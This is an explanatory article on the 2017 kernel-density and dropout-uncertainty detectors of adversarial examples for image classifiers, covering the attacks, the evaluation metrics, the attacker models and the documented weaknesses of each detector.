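# The 2017 kernel-density and dropout-uncertainty detectors of adversarial examples, and why they fail when the protected model changes

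## Adversarial examples, and what a detector has to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in images, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network label a panda as a gibbon. A detector runs beside the model and tries to identify adversarial examples so that the system can reject them. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues proposed two detectors in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). The first measures how close the network's internal representation of an input is to its representations of the training data. The second measures how much the network's predictions vary when units are dropped at random. Both rely on measurements taken inside one particular trained network, the protected model.

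### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and outputs a probability for each class. Much of the research uses two small collections of images. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. Each colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 picture is a list of 3,072 numbers.

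Between input and output stands a stack of layers. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a typical layer computes

F(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

A layer of a neural network multiplies the numbers from the layer below by a matrix of weights θ, adds a vector of biases b, and applies a simple non-linear function σ, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the layer's activations. A network's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers, and the non-linear function they use. Training sets the weights (which include the biases from here on) by adjusting them step by step to reduce a loss, which measures the error on the training images. Two networks can share an architecture and have quite different weights, for instance because training started from different random values.

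The network's last set of weights produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. The last hidden layer comes just before the logits, and its activations for a given input are that input's features. In the CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner attacked, this layer has 256 units, so the network reduces 3,072 pixel values to 256 features and computes its ten logits from those.

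### Four attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimisation search to make barely perceptible changes to photographs that a leading network of the day had classified correctly. The network then labelled every altered picture they displayed an ostrich. They also found that altered images often transfer, meaning that images made to fool one network also fool another trained separately. In one test on digits, 20.3% of the images made for one small network also fooled a second, smaller one. Larger random noise fooled that second network on none of them.

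Distortion is the size of the change, usually measured as the L2, or Euclidean, length of the difference between the original and adversarial images. Some attacks instead limit the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value, or the L0 distance, which is the number of altered pixels. Feinman and colleagues tested their detectors on four attacks.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

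x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the training loss for weights θ, image x and correct label y. Its gradient with respect to x gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount ε. Unlike training, the attack uses the gradient to change the image and leaves the weights fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as many small changes adding up. If a unit has n inputs and its weights have average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the unit's activation by εmn, which grows with n even though no pixel moves by more than ε. With ε at 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

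The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this step at a smaller size, each time clipping every pixel back to within ε of its original value. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each pixel by one brightness level out of 255 per step. On a large collection of photographs, they found that the repeated small steps fooled the classifier more often than the single step and made finer changes, as long as ε stayed moderate. The attacker can stop BIM as soon as the label flips or continue well past that point.

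The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels by a lot. It computes how strongly each pixel affects the output for each class, alters the pair of pixels that most raises the output for a chosen wrong class while lowering the others, and repeats. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used it to make a classifier assign MNIST digits to a chosen wrong class 97.10% of the time, altering 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

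The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works. In its L2 form it uses gradient descent to minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max over i≠t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

where Z stands for the logits and t for the wrong class that the attacker wants. The first term is the distortion. The second stays positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than t, and stops falling once t leads by the margin κ. With κ at zero the image lands only just inside the wrong class, and a larger κ gives a confident mistake. A binary search finds a suitable constant c. There are L0 and L∞ versions too. Carlini and Wagner built the attack to test defensive distillation, a way of training that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attack succeeded on every image. The form of the objective is worth remembering, because an attacker who has a further obstacle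 to get past can add a further term.

### From correcting to detecting

The obvious defence is a classifier that labels altered inputs correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training set, and cut their network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the network still made its remaining mistakes with high confidence, and stronger attacks soon defeated many other early defences. Carlini and Wagner (2017) judged in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that no existing defence could classify adversarial examples correctly, and said this was why researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting them.

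Detecting adversarial examples seems easier than classifying them correctly. A detector doesn't have to recover the right label, and it affects the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs only when it rejects a harmless one.

Models have become better at classifying adversarial examples correctly since 2017, but the robust ones are still less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 75.28% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. On unaltered images it scores 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. An operator who chooses the robust model gives up about six percentage points of accuracy on unaltered images and still misclassifies about a quarter of images under attack, so the original reason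 for detecting adversarial examples remains.

### The off-manifold idea

A detector needs a property that distinguishes adversarial inputs from natural ones. Feinman and colleagues started from the fact that natural images fill almost none of the space of possible images. A picture with every pixel set at random, for example, looks like static. A photograph of a cat can vary in pose, light and background, but it has far fewer independent ways to vary than pixels. The thin region that natural images occupy is called the data manifold.

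Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class spread over about 10 or 20 of the 3,072 dimensions of pixel space, depending on the method of estimation. The set of all inputs that an ordinary network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence spreads over about 3,060. Nearly any picture is therefore close to an input that the network would confidently label "cat", and hardly any of those inputs look like cats.

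Feinman and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial change does not alter what a picture shows, so it must push the picture off the manifold. They stated this as an assumption, and it is only one of several explanations for why adversarial examples exist. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) list it with two others, the near-linear behaviour of networks and their reliance on fragile statistical regularities. They treat the question as open.

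The best direct evidence that adversarial examples leave the data manifold comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They generated letters from known fonts and transformations, so they knew the manifold exactly and could compute the nearest point on it to any altered image. For ordinary adversarial examples, that point was almost always the original image, which means the attack had left the manifold nearly at right angles. A cruder test on real handwritten characters gave a similar result.

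But the same experiments also found adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, or at least on a learned approximation of it. These took more work to find, and they changed the image in meaningful ways, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses artificial data on the surface of a sphere, where an attack stays on the manifold if it keeps the length of the input vector fixed. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for on-manifold attacks than for off-manifold ones.

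So leaving the manifold looks more like a feature of common attacks than of adversarial examples in general. Stutz and colleagues suggest that it is the easiest way to fool a well-trained classifier, so an attack that optimises only for fooling the classifier will do it. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) points out that it is hard to decide whether a single image lies on or off the manifold, and that defences based on the idea have a poor record. Nobody has the manifold of real photographs to measure against, so any detector built on it must use a stand-in. Both 2017 detectors derive theirs from the protected model.

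### Hits, false alarms and ROC-AUC

A detector of this sort gives each input a suspicion score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. For example, four adversarial images might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five benign images might score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

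| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the first rate against the second for every possible threshold, and the ROC-AUC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random benign one. The example has 20 pairs of one adversarial and one benign image, and the adversarial image scores higher in 17 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. Papers often report the ROC-AUC as a percentage.

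ROC-AUC is convenient because it needs no choice of threshold, but for the same reason it can hide large differences in how detectors perform at a given threshold. For example, two detectors can both have a ROC-AUC of 0.85. The first ranks 85% of adversarial inputs above every benign one and the other 15% below them all, so it can catch 85% of attacks without any false alarms. The second ranks 15% of benign inputs above every adversarial one and the rest below them all, so it can't catch any attacks without also rejecting 15% of benign inputs.

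False alarms are a bigger problem when adversarial images are rare. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% has a ROC-AUC of at least about 0.92, assuming the ROC curve has its usual concave shape. If 100 of 100,000 incoming images are adversarial, this detector catches 90 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.09%.

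Actual detectors have fallen well short of that. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt two detectors trained to tell adversarial images from natural ones. On MNIST, both caught at least about 98% of attacks. On CIFAR-10, for which their inventors had made no claims, catching 70% of attacks meant a false positive rate of 40%.

### Three attackers

Any detection rate depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner evaluated detectors against three attackers.

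The zero-knowledge attacker does not know about the detector and makes adversarial examples for the classifier alone, which is called an oblivious attack. A detector that fails against this attack will also fail against the others.

The perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about the classifier and the detector, including the detector's parameters. In an adaptive attack, this attacker searches for an input that both fools the classifier and passes the detector. Assuming this much knowledge is reasonable because secrecy is weak protection. An attacker who can only query a model can often train an imitation of it and attack that.

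The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and training procedure, but not its parameters or exact training data. The attacker trains a substitute in the same way on separate data, runs the adaptive attack on it, and relies on the resulting adversarial examples to transfer to the original detector.

Operators may retrain their classifiers, fine-tune them on new data or replace them with other architectures. How well does a detector fitted to one network work once the attacker adapts to it, and how much of that performance remains once the network also changes?

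## Kernel density: how close an input lies to the training data inside the network

The density detector of Feinman and colleagues compares an input's features with those of the training images in the class the network predicts for it. If the network labels a picture "cat", the picture's features should lie among those of the training images of cats. If they lie far away, the detector flags the picture.

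The operator first passes every training image through the trained network, records its features, and sorts the results by the image's true label. These are the reference features. Each new input then goes through five steps:

1. The network classifies the input and predicts a class, t.
2. The detector reads the input's features from the last hidden layer.
3. It measures the distance from those features to the reference features of every training image in class t.
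4. A Gaussian kernel turns each distance into a number between 0 and 1, and the detector averages these numbers.
5. The detector flags the input if the average falls below a threshold.

### The formula

The density score of an input x is

K(x) = (1 / |Xₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

where the sum runs over all training images xᵢ in Xₜ. Here Xₜ is the set of training images whose true label is the predicted class t, and |Xₜ| is the number of them. φ(x) is the feature vector of the input, φ(xᵢ) is the feature vector of a training image, and the double bars stand for Euclidean length. σ is the bandwidth. A training image contributes 1 if its features coincide with the input's, about 0.37 if they are one bandwidth away, and about 0.02 at two bandwidths.

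The minus sign makes the contribution shrink with distance. Carlini and Wagner print the formula without it, which must be a slip, since the score would then be highest for inputs farthest from the training data. Wiyatno and colleagues keep the sign but write the formula with logits instead of the last hidden layer's activations. The code that Feinman and colleagues released uses the hidden layer's activations.

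Their paper also defines the score as a plain sum, without dividing by |Xₜ|. This multiplies every score in a class by the same number, so the ranking within the class stays the same, but a single threshold for all classes would favour those with more training images. The released code takes the average, as in the formula above.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has only two features, and the predicted class has three training images with reference features (4, 0), (5, 0) and (4, 1). The squared bandwidth σ² is 2 and the threshold is 0.2. A normal input has features (4, 0.5), and an adversarial input that the network assigns to the same class has features (2, 2).

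| Reference features | Squared distance to normal input | Kernel value | Squared distance to adversarial input | Kernel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.25 | 0.882 | 8 | 0.018 |
| (5, 0) | 1.25 | 0.535 | 13 | 0.002 |
| (4, 1) | 0.25 | 0.882 | 5 | 0.082 |
| Average | | 0.767 | | 0.034 |

The normal input scores well above 0.2 and passes. The adversarial input scores well below it, so the detector flags it.

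In practice, Feinman and colleagues set the threshold on the negative logarithm of the density, so a more suspicious input gets a higher number. The normal input then scores 0.27, the adversarial one 3.38, and the threshold becomes 1.61. The decisions stay the same, but logarithms are easier to handle when a network has hundreds of features, because the raw kernel values become tiny. If two images differ by 0.1 in each of 512 features, the squared distance is 5.12, and the kernel value is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ with the bandwidth that the released code uses for CIFAR-10.

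### Why the last hidden layer

The same formula could take raw pixels as input, but pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same thing. Shifting a handwritten 1 sideways by the width of its stroke leaves almost no overlap between its dark pixels and the original's, so the shifted 1 can be farther from the original than a 7 drawn in the original's position.

Feinman and colleagues give two reasons for using the last hidden layer. The first is that it has fewer dimensions than the input. In their released code, the layer has 128 units for MNIST and 512 for CIFAR-10, while the images have 784 and 3,072 pixel values. The second is that deeper layers seem to flatten the data manifold. Flattening matters because the kernel depends only on straight-line distance to each training image. On a strongly curved manifold, a straight line between two natural images passes through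 points that correspond to no natural image, so a point can be close to the training data and still be off the manifold.

The idea of flattening comes from *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012), which interpolated in a straight line between neighbouring images in a network's internal representation and turned the intermediate points back into images. These images looked more plausible when the interpolation was done in a deeper layer. This supports the choice of a late layer only indirectly, because the networks tested included autoencoders and Boltzmann machines, which learn to model images without labels, whereas the detector uses a classifier's features.

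Carlini and Wagner argue that a simple statistical rule should work better on later layers than on pixels, because later layers capture more of what a picture shows. In their tests, all the detectors that worked directly on pixels failed against strong attacks.

Using the last hidden layer also ties the score to the classification. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a bias, so the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space. An attack that changes the label must move the features across such a boundary. The density score then measures whether the features have also reached the area around the new class's training images.

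Even 128 features are a lot for this method. The released code uses the Python library scikit-learn, whose guide *Density Estimation* warns that kernel density estimation gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. The number of points needed to fill a space rises exponentially with its dimension, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class to cover 512 dimensions. The estimate can be useful only if the features of each class occupy a much smaller part of that space.

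### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth sets how far each training image's influence reaches. If it is very small, the nearest reference features dominate the average, and the density estimate becomes a set of narrow spikes with gaps between them. Natural images that fall into a gap get very low scores. In the worked example, cutting σ² from 2 to 0.02 drops the normal input's score from 0.767 to about 0.0000025, far below the threshold.

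A very large bandwidth blurs the estimate. With σ² at 200, the normal input scores 0.997 and the adversarial one 0.958, so both pass. A higher threshold could still separate these two, but blurring can also reverse the order of the scores. Suppose a class's two training images have features at 0 and 4 on a line. With σ² at 2, the midpoint scores 0.14 and each training point scores 0.50. With σ² at 32, the midpoint scores 0.88 and each training point 0.80. In general, with a very large bandwidth, inputs rank by their distance from the class average, even if no training image lies near that average.

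Feinman and colleagues recommend the bandwidth that maximises the log-likelihood of the training features. This requires cross-validation, in which some images are held out and scored against the rest. Otherwise each image would sit on its own kernel, and the best bandwidth would always be zero. They add that a larger training set allows a smaller bandwidth, because the gaps between points are narrower.

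The released code uses bandwidths chosen by cross-validation, which are 1.20 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.00 for SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. They need converting for the formula above because the library writes its Gaussian kernel as exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance and h the bandwidth, so σ² equals 2h². This makes σ² 2.88 for MNIST, about 0.135 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for SVHN, the value in the worked example.

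Other researchers have tuned the detector for their own networks. Ma, Li and colleagues built on the released code in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018). *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) compares eight detectors and adds Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Bandwidth | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
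|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.00 | – |
| Ma and colleagues | 3.79 | 0.26 | 1.0 | – |
| *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* | 1.26 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.26 |

The CIFAR-10 and SVHN values agree, but for MNIST Ma and colleagues chose a bandwidth about three times as large. They used a different network and also a different criterion, picking the bandwidth with the highest ROC-AUC averaged over five attacks, so it is unclear which change caused the difference. Their criterion optimises detection performance directly, but it requires adversarial examples, whereas the likelihood method needs only the training images. The bandwidth it selects may also suit only the attacks used for tuning.

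A poorly chosen bandwidth can make the detector less effective. When Ma and colleagues varied the bandwidth, the density detector's ROC-AUC changed more than their own detector's did when they varied its main setting. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* gives an unsuitable bandwidth as one reason why the combined density and dropout detector failed against several attacks on Tiny ImageNet. The released code prints a warning that its bandwidths are optimal for the specific networks in the paper, and that anyone who changes the network has to optimise them again.

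Some kernel methods are less sensitive to bandwidth. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector that tests whole sets of images at once and starts from the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth from the typical distance between data points. Varying the bandwidth from a quarter of that value to four times it changed the detector's power, its chance of recognising an adversarial set, by at most 0.008. Averaging over many images probably reduces the sensitivity, but the 2017 detector has to judge each image alone.

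*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) avoids having to choose a fixed bandwidth. It also stores the training set's features from the layer before the output, sorted by class, but it estimates density from the distance to an input's neighbours in each class, so the radius grows where training images are sparse. The paper uses these densities to decide which test inputs to prioritise.

### Which adversarial examples density can catch

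Feinman and colleagues call the part of the data manifold that belongs to one class its submanifold. An attack moves an image off the submanifold of its true class and across the decision boundary. They distinguish three places where the image can end up.

An adversarial image can lie **far from the wrong class's submanifold**. It has crossed the boundary but is nowhere near the training images of its new class. The adversarial input in the worked example is like this, and density detects it easily.

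An adversarial input can lie near the wrong class's submanifold but far from the decision boundary. The paper illustrates this with an adversarial image in a pocket of the submanifold, close to many training images but where no natural image would occur. Kernel density can fail completely in this case. In the worked example, an adversarial input with features (4.5, 0.5) would lie between the three training images and score 0.779, slightly more than the normal input. Dropout uncertainty is unlikely to help either, because the network's predictions tend to be stable far from the boundary.

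An adversarial input may lie **near both the wrong class's submanifold and the decision boundary**. The two classes are close together there, so a small change to the input is enough to change the label. The density score may again look normal. Feinman and colleagues added dropout uncertainty for this case, since predictions near a boundary should vary more when units drop out.

So density is reliable in only one of the three cases. These cases show why the detector might miss an attack. The paper illustrates them with two-dimensional drawings and does not measure how often each occurs in a real network, so they can't be used to estimate how often the detector will miss attacks.

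Ma and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a constructed example. A normal point and an adversarial point each have 50 neighbours within the same distance, the same average distance to their neighbours, and the same kernel density of 0.92. But the number of neighbours grows much faster with distance around the adversarial point, as it would in a space of four or more dimensions, than around the normal point, where it grows roughly as it would along a line or a narrow band. Adding up the kernel values into a density score discards this difference. Ma and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the growth rate, called local intrinsic dimensionality, which outscored density on all the oblivious attacks they tried.

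### Following an attack step by step

Feinman and colleagues checked their reasoning by running BIM on a few MNIST digits. After each step, they computed the altered image's density among the training images of its true class and among those of the wrong class that the network finally predicted.

As the attack went on, the density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose. The two usually crossed near the step where the network changed its prediction. Feinman and colleagues interpreted this as the image leaving its own class's submanifold and moving towards the wrong class's submanifold without quite reaching it.

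The detector always uses the curve for the predicted class, so its score falls along the true-class curve until the label flips and then rises along the wrong-class curve. On these digits, an attack that stops right after the flip should therefore be the easiest to catch, and one that continues can regain some density. But this check covered only a handful of simple images, and the pattern is not general. In the paper's larger tests, continuing BIM past the flip made low density less common on MNIST but more common on CIFAR-10.

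The experiment also shows that the attacker's steps change the density. BIM raised the density for the wrong class by making the network more confident in the wrong label, even though the attack does not target density.

### Memory and running cost

The detector must store the features of the whole training set. For CIFAR-10, that means 50,000 images with 512 features each, or 25.6 million numbers, almost nine times the network's roughly 2.9 million weights. The features take up about 102 megabytes at four bytes per number, and twice that in the released code, which uses eight bytes. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images and 128 features each, the total is about 31 megabytes at four bytes per number.

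The density score can't be computed without the reference features, so the detector has to store them. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* rates the storage overhead of the combined density and dropout detector as very small, on the mistaken grounds that only the final classifier's parameters need saving. A hundred megabytes of features is no problem on a server but could be one on a small device, and the total grows with the training set. A million images with 2,048 features each would need about 8 gigabytes.

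The density score adds little computation on these small datasets. The detector compares an input only with the training images of its predicted class. For CIFAR-10, that means 5,000 comparisons across 512 features, or about 2.6 million multiplications. Classifying the input takes the network about 41 million, so the density score adds roughly 6%.

The computation grows in proportion to the number of images per class. scikit-learn can arrange the reference features in a tree so that a query skips distant groups of points, but Ma and colleagues note that such indexes become inefficient when the data have too many dimensions. Their detector compares each input with a random sample of 100 training images. The density detector could also use a sample, but the reference points would then be farther apart, so it would need a larger bandwidth.

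Once the operator has set it up, the density detector has stored:

- the reference features, which the protected model computed from the training images, sorted by class;
- the position of the layer that supplies the features;
- the bandwidth, tuned to the spacing of those reference features;
- the threshold, chosen from the scores that the protected model's features produce.

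## Dropout uncertainty: how much predictions vary when units are dropped

Feinman and colleagues added dropout uncertainty to catch some of the adversarial inputs that the kernel-density detector misses. They run the same input through the network many times, switch off a different random set of units each time, and measure how much the predictions vary. They treat an input as more likely to be adversarial when its predictions vary more.

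### Leaving dropout on

A large network can overfit, which means it fits its training images so closely that it does badly on other images. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) greatly reduced overfitting with dropout, a training method that left out a random half of the hidden units on each training case. Because any unit may be left out, training can't produce units that are useful only in combination with particular others.

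Each random choice of dropped units leaves a smaller, "thinned" network. A layer of 512 units has 2⁵¹² thinned versions, all sharing the same weights. After training, operators normally turn dropout off and use the full network, scaling its weights by the probability of keeping a unit so that each layer's input is about as large as in training. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) explains that this single network approximates the average prediction of all the thinned ones. Its output for a given input is the same every time.

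The detector leaves dropout on at test time, so each pass drops a different set of units and the outputs differ. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed this technique, called Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* to measure a network's uncertainty. It works on any network trained with dropout, without changing the network. If a network has no dropout layers, every pass gives the same output and the measured uncertainty is always zero.

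### Computing the score

The detector runs the input through the network T times and records the class probabilities y₁, …, y_T. Feinman and colleagues used 50 passes. The dropout uncertainty is

U(x) = (1/T) · Σ ‖yᵢ‖² − ‖ (1/T) · Σ yᵢ ‖²

or the mean squared length of the outputs minus the squared length of their mean. If U(x) exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the input.

Here is an example with two classes and four passes:

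| Pass | Class A | Class B | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The average output, (0.5, 0.5), has a squared length of 0.50, so the score is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. The score measures how much the output varies between passes, so four identical outputs would give a score of 0, even if each were (0.5, 0.5), an even split between the two classes.

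For two classes, the score can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when half the passes give (1, 0) and the other half give (0, 1). For ten classes, the limit is 0.9. Useful thresholds are much lower. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector for MNIST, a threshold of 0.02 caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images with a false positive rate below 1%.

Feinman and colleagues describe their score as the mean of an "uncertainty vector", but their formula gives a single number, the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. The mismatch probably comes from Gal and Ghahramani, who write outputs as row vectors. With row vectors, the same expression gives a matrix with each class's variance on its diagonal, and the mean of that diagonal is the score Feinman and colleagues describe. *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the sum, written as the trace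 of the matrix. The sum equals the mean times the number of classes, so both rank inputs identically and have the same ROC-AUC, but they need different thresholds. In the example, the mean is 0.095. With ten classes, a threshold of 0.02 on the sum becomes 0.002 on the mean.

Because the dropped units are random, the score changes slightly each time the detector computes it. An input close to the threshold may pass once and fail the next time. More passes make the score steadier but require more computation. Fifty full passes through the CIFAR-10 network would take about 2 billion multiplications. But that network has dropout only after its last pooling layer, so an operator can run the earlier layers once and repeat only the final ones. Those final layers use each weight once per pass, so 50 repeats take at most about 145 million multiplications. The dropout detector stores no training data,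 unlike the density detector.

### The Bayesian argument

The reason for treating disagreement between thinned networks as a sign of uncertainty comes from Bayesian neural networks. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many others would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian neural network treats the weights as unknown. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights, and updates that distribution to a posterior using the training data. It classifies an input by averaging the predictions of networks drawn from the posterior. If those networks disagree, the training data do not determine how to classify that input.

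The exact posterior is out of reach for a neural network, so researchers replace it with a simpler distribution q and adjust q to be as close to the posterior as possible. This is called variational inference. Gal and Ghahramani chose a q in which each layer's weight matrix is

W = M · diag(z)

where M is a fixed matrix and each entry of z is randomly 1 or 0. A zero wipes out all the weights leading from one unit, which has the same effect as dropping the unit. Drawing a network from q therefore amounts to running M with dropout. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) applies the same idea to the kind of network used for images.

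What remains is to show that dropout training finds a good M. Bringing q close to the posterior means minimising

−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL( q(ω) ‖ p(ω) )

where ω stands for all the weights, X and Y for the training inputs and labels, and p(ω) for the prior. The first term is the average training loss of networks drawn from q. It can be estimated with one random draw per training image, which is exactly what dropout training does. The second term measures how far q is from the prior. For a Gaussian prior it is approximately a penalty on large weights, which many networks already use under the name of weight decay. A network trained with dropout and weight decay has therefore already been fitted as an approximate Bayesian model, and leaving dropout on draws samples from it.

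### What the approximation assumes

The derivation approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that places a probability distribution on functions and feeds the output of one layer into the next. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani assume dropout before every layer of weights, a Gaussian prior that matches the weight decay, and many hidden units. Their approximating distribution, q, includes Gaussian noise around each weight, which they make so small that a computer rounds it to zero.

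The 2017 networks meet these conditions only in part. They use dropout only in the last few layers, so the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, are the same on every pass. The score can so reflect uncertainty about the final layers but not about the features they receive. Feinman and colleagues also trained without weight decay, reasoning that dropout already limits overfitting. In the classification version of the derivation, this corresponds to a prior so broad that it doesn't constrain the weights.

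Dropout uncertainty also depends on the network's architecture. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on a series of carbon dioxide measurements and had them predict values beyond the training data. Uncertainty kept growing in networks that replace negative activations with zero, but stayed bounded in networks that use the tanh function, whose output levels off.

A detector doesn't need a faithful posterior, though. It only needs adversarial inputs to score higher than benign ones.

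### Near a decision boundary

Feinman and colleagues use a one-dimensional Gaussian process to illustrate what uncertainty can add. Two test points lie equally far from their nearest training points, but the model is much more uncertain about one of them. A detector that used only this distance would treat them alike.

Dropout should add this kind of information near the decision boundary, because each thinned network places the boundary slightly differently. An input near the boundary can therefore get different labels on different passes.

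The softmax function strengthens this effect because the same variation in the logits produces a much smaller score far from the decision boundary. Suppose there are two classes, and dropping units moves the gap between their logits up or down by 1. If the average gap is 0, the probability of the first class varies between 0.27 and 0.73, and the score is about 0.11. If the average gap is 8, the probability varies only between 0.9991 and 0.9999, and the score is about 0.0000003.

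Gal and Ghahramani rotated a handwritten 1 in 12 steps. Their network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. In the middle of the sequence, the probabilities from 100 passes scattered across almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

### Deep inside the wrong class

An attacker can lower the score by making the network more confident in the wrong label. A list of class probabilities has a squared length of at most 1, so the score is at most 1 minus the squared length of the average output. If the average output gives one class a probability of 0.99, the score is at most 0.0199, just below Carlini and Wagner's threshold.

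On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues found that 83.4% of adversarial images had higher dropout uncertainty than their originals when BIM stopped as soon as the label flipped, but only 4.0% did when BIM continued well past that point. In the second case, a detector that flags high uncertainty would tend to reject the originals before the adversarial copies. BIM can therefore defeat this signal by running longer, even though it does not target the detector.

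Smith and Gal (2018) explain why this is a general problem in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. Attacks raise the probability of a wrong class or lower that of the right one, and this tends to make the output more confident as a side effect. When the average prediction is confident, the dropout passes can't disagree much by any standard measure.

### Critics of dropout variance

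Smith and Gal also gave the score a stronger theoretical basis. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the input itself. A sloppy digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is ambiguous but not adversarial, so a detector should let it pass. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is mutual information, the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs. Smith and Gal showed that the variance score is the first term in a series expansion of mutual information. In the four-pass example, the mutual information is 0.21 and the variance score is 0.19.

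They tested the distinction on MNIST by blending pairs of digits. Blending the pixels directly gave images unlike any real digit, and mutual information rose. Blending the digits inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, gave plausible but ambiguous digits, and mutual information stayed roughly constant. Entropy rose in both cases. This favours variance over entropy as a detection score. It also means that an input near a boundary raises the score only if the thinned networks disagree about where the boundary lies.

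In the same paper, Smith and Gal found a serious weakness in dropout uncertainty. They compressed MNIST into two dimensions, turned each point of that space back into an image, and measured the network's uncertainty about it. They found "holes", regions far from any training data where the images were nonsense but the predictions were confident. In one case, the network confidently classified a meaningless shape as a 2. An attack could search for these holes. Smith and Gal suggest that the holes arise because dropout samples networks around only one good solution, while the true posterior includes many.

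They proposed combining several dropout networks trained from different starting points, which made some of the holes less pronounced. But *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) found that when the attacker targeted uncertainty itself, ensembles were the least robust of the methods it tested and MC dropout tended to be the most robust.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, conclude that MC dropout is essentially non-Bayesian. Dropout can produce only a finite set of networks, all made by setting some weights of a single network to zero. In their example with ten weights, none of the 1,024 possible functions is the true one, so the supposed posterior assigns zero probability to the true function. The spread of the predictions also depends on a dropout rate that the user picks, often to maximise accuracy.

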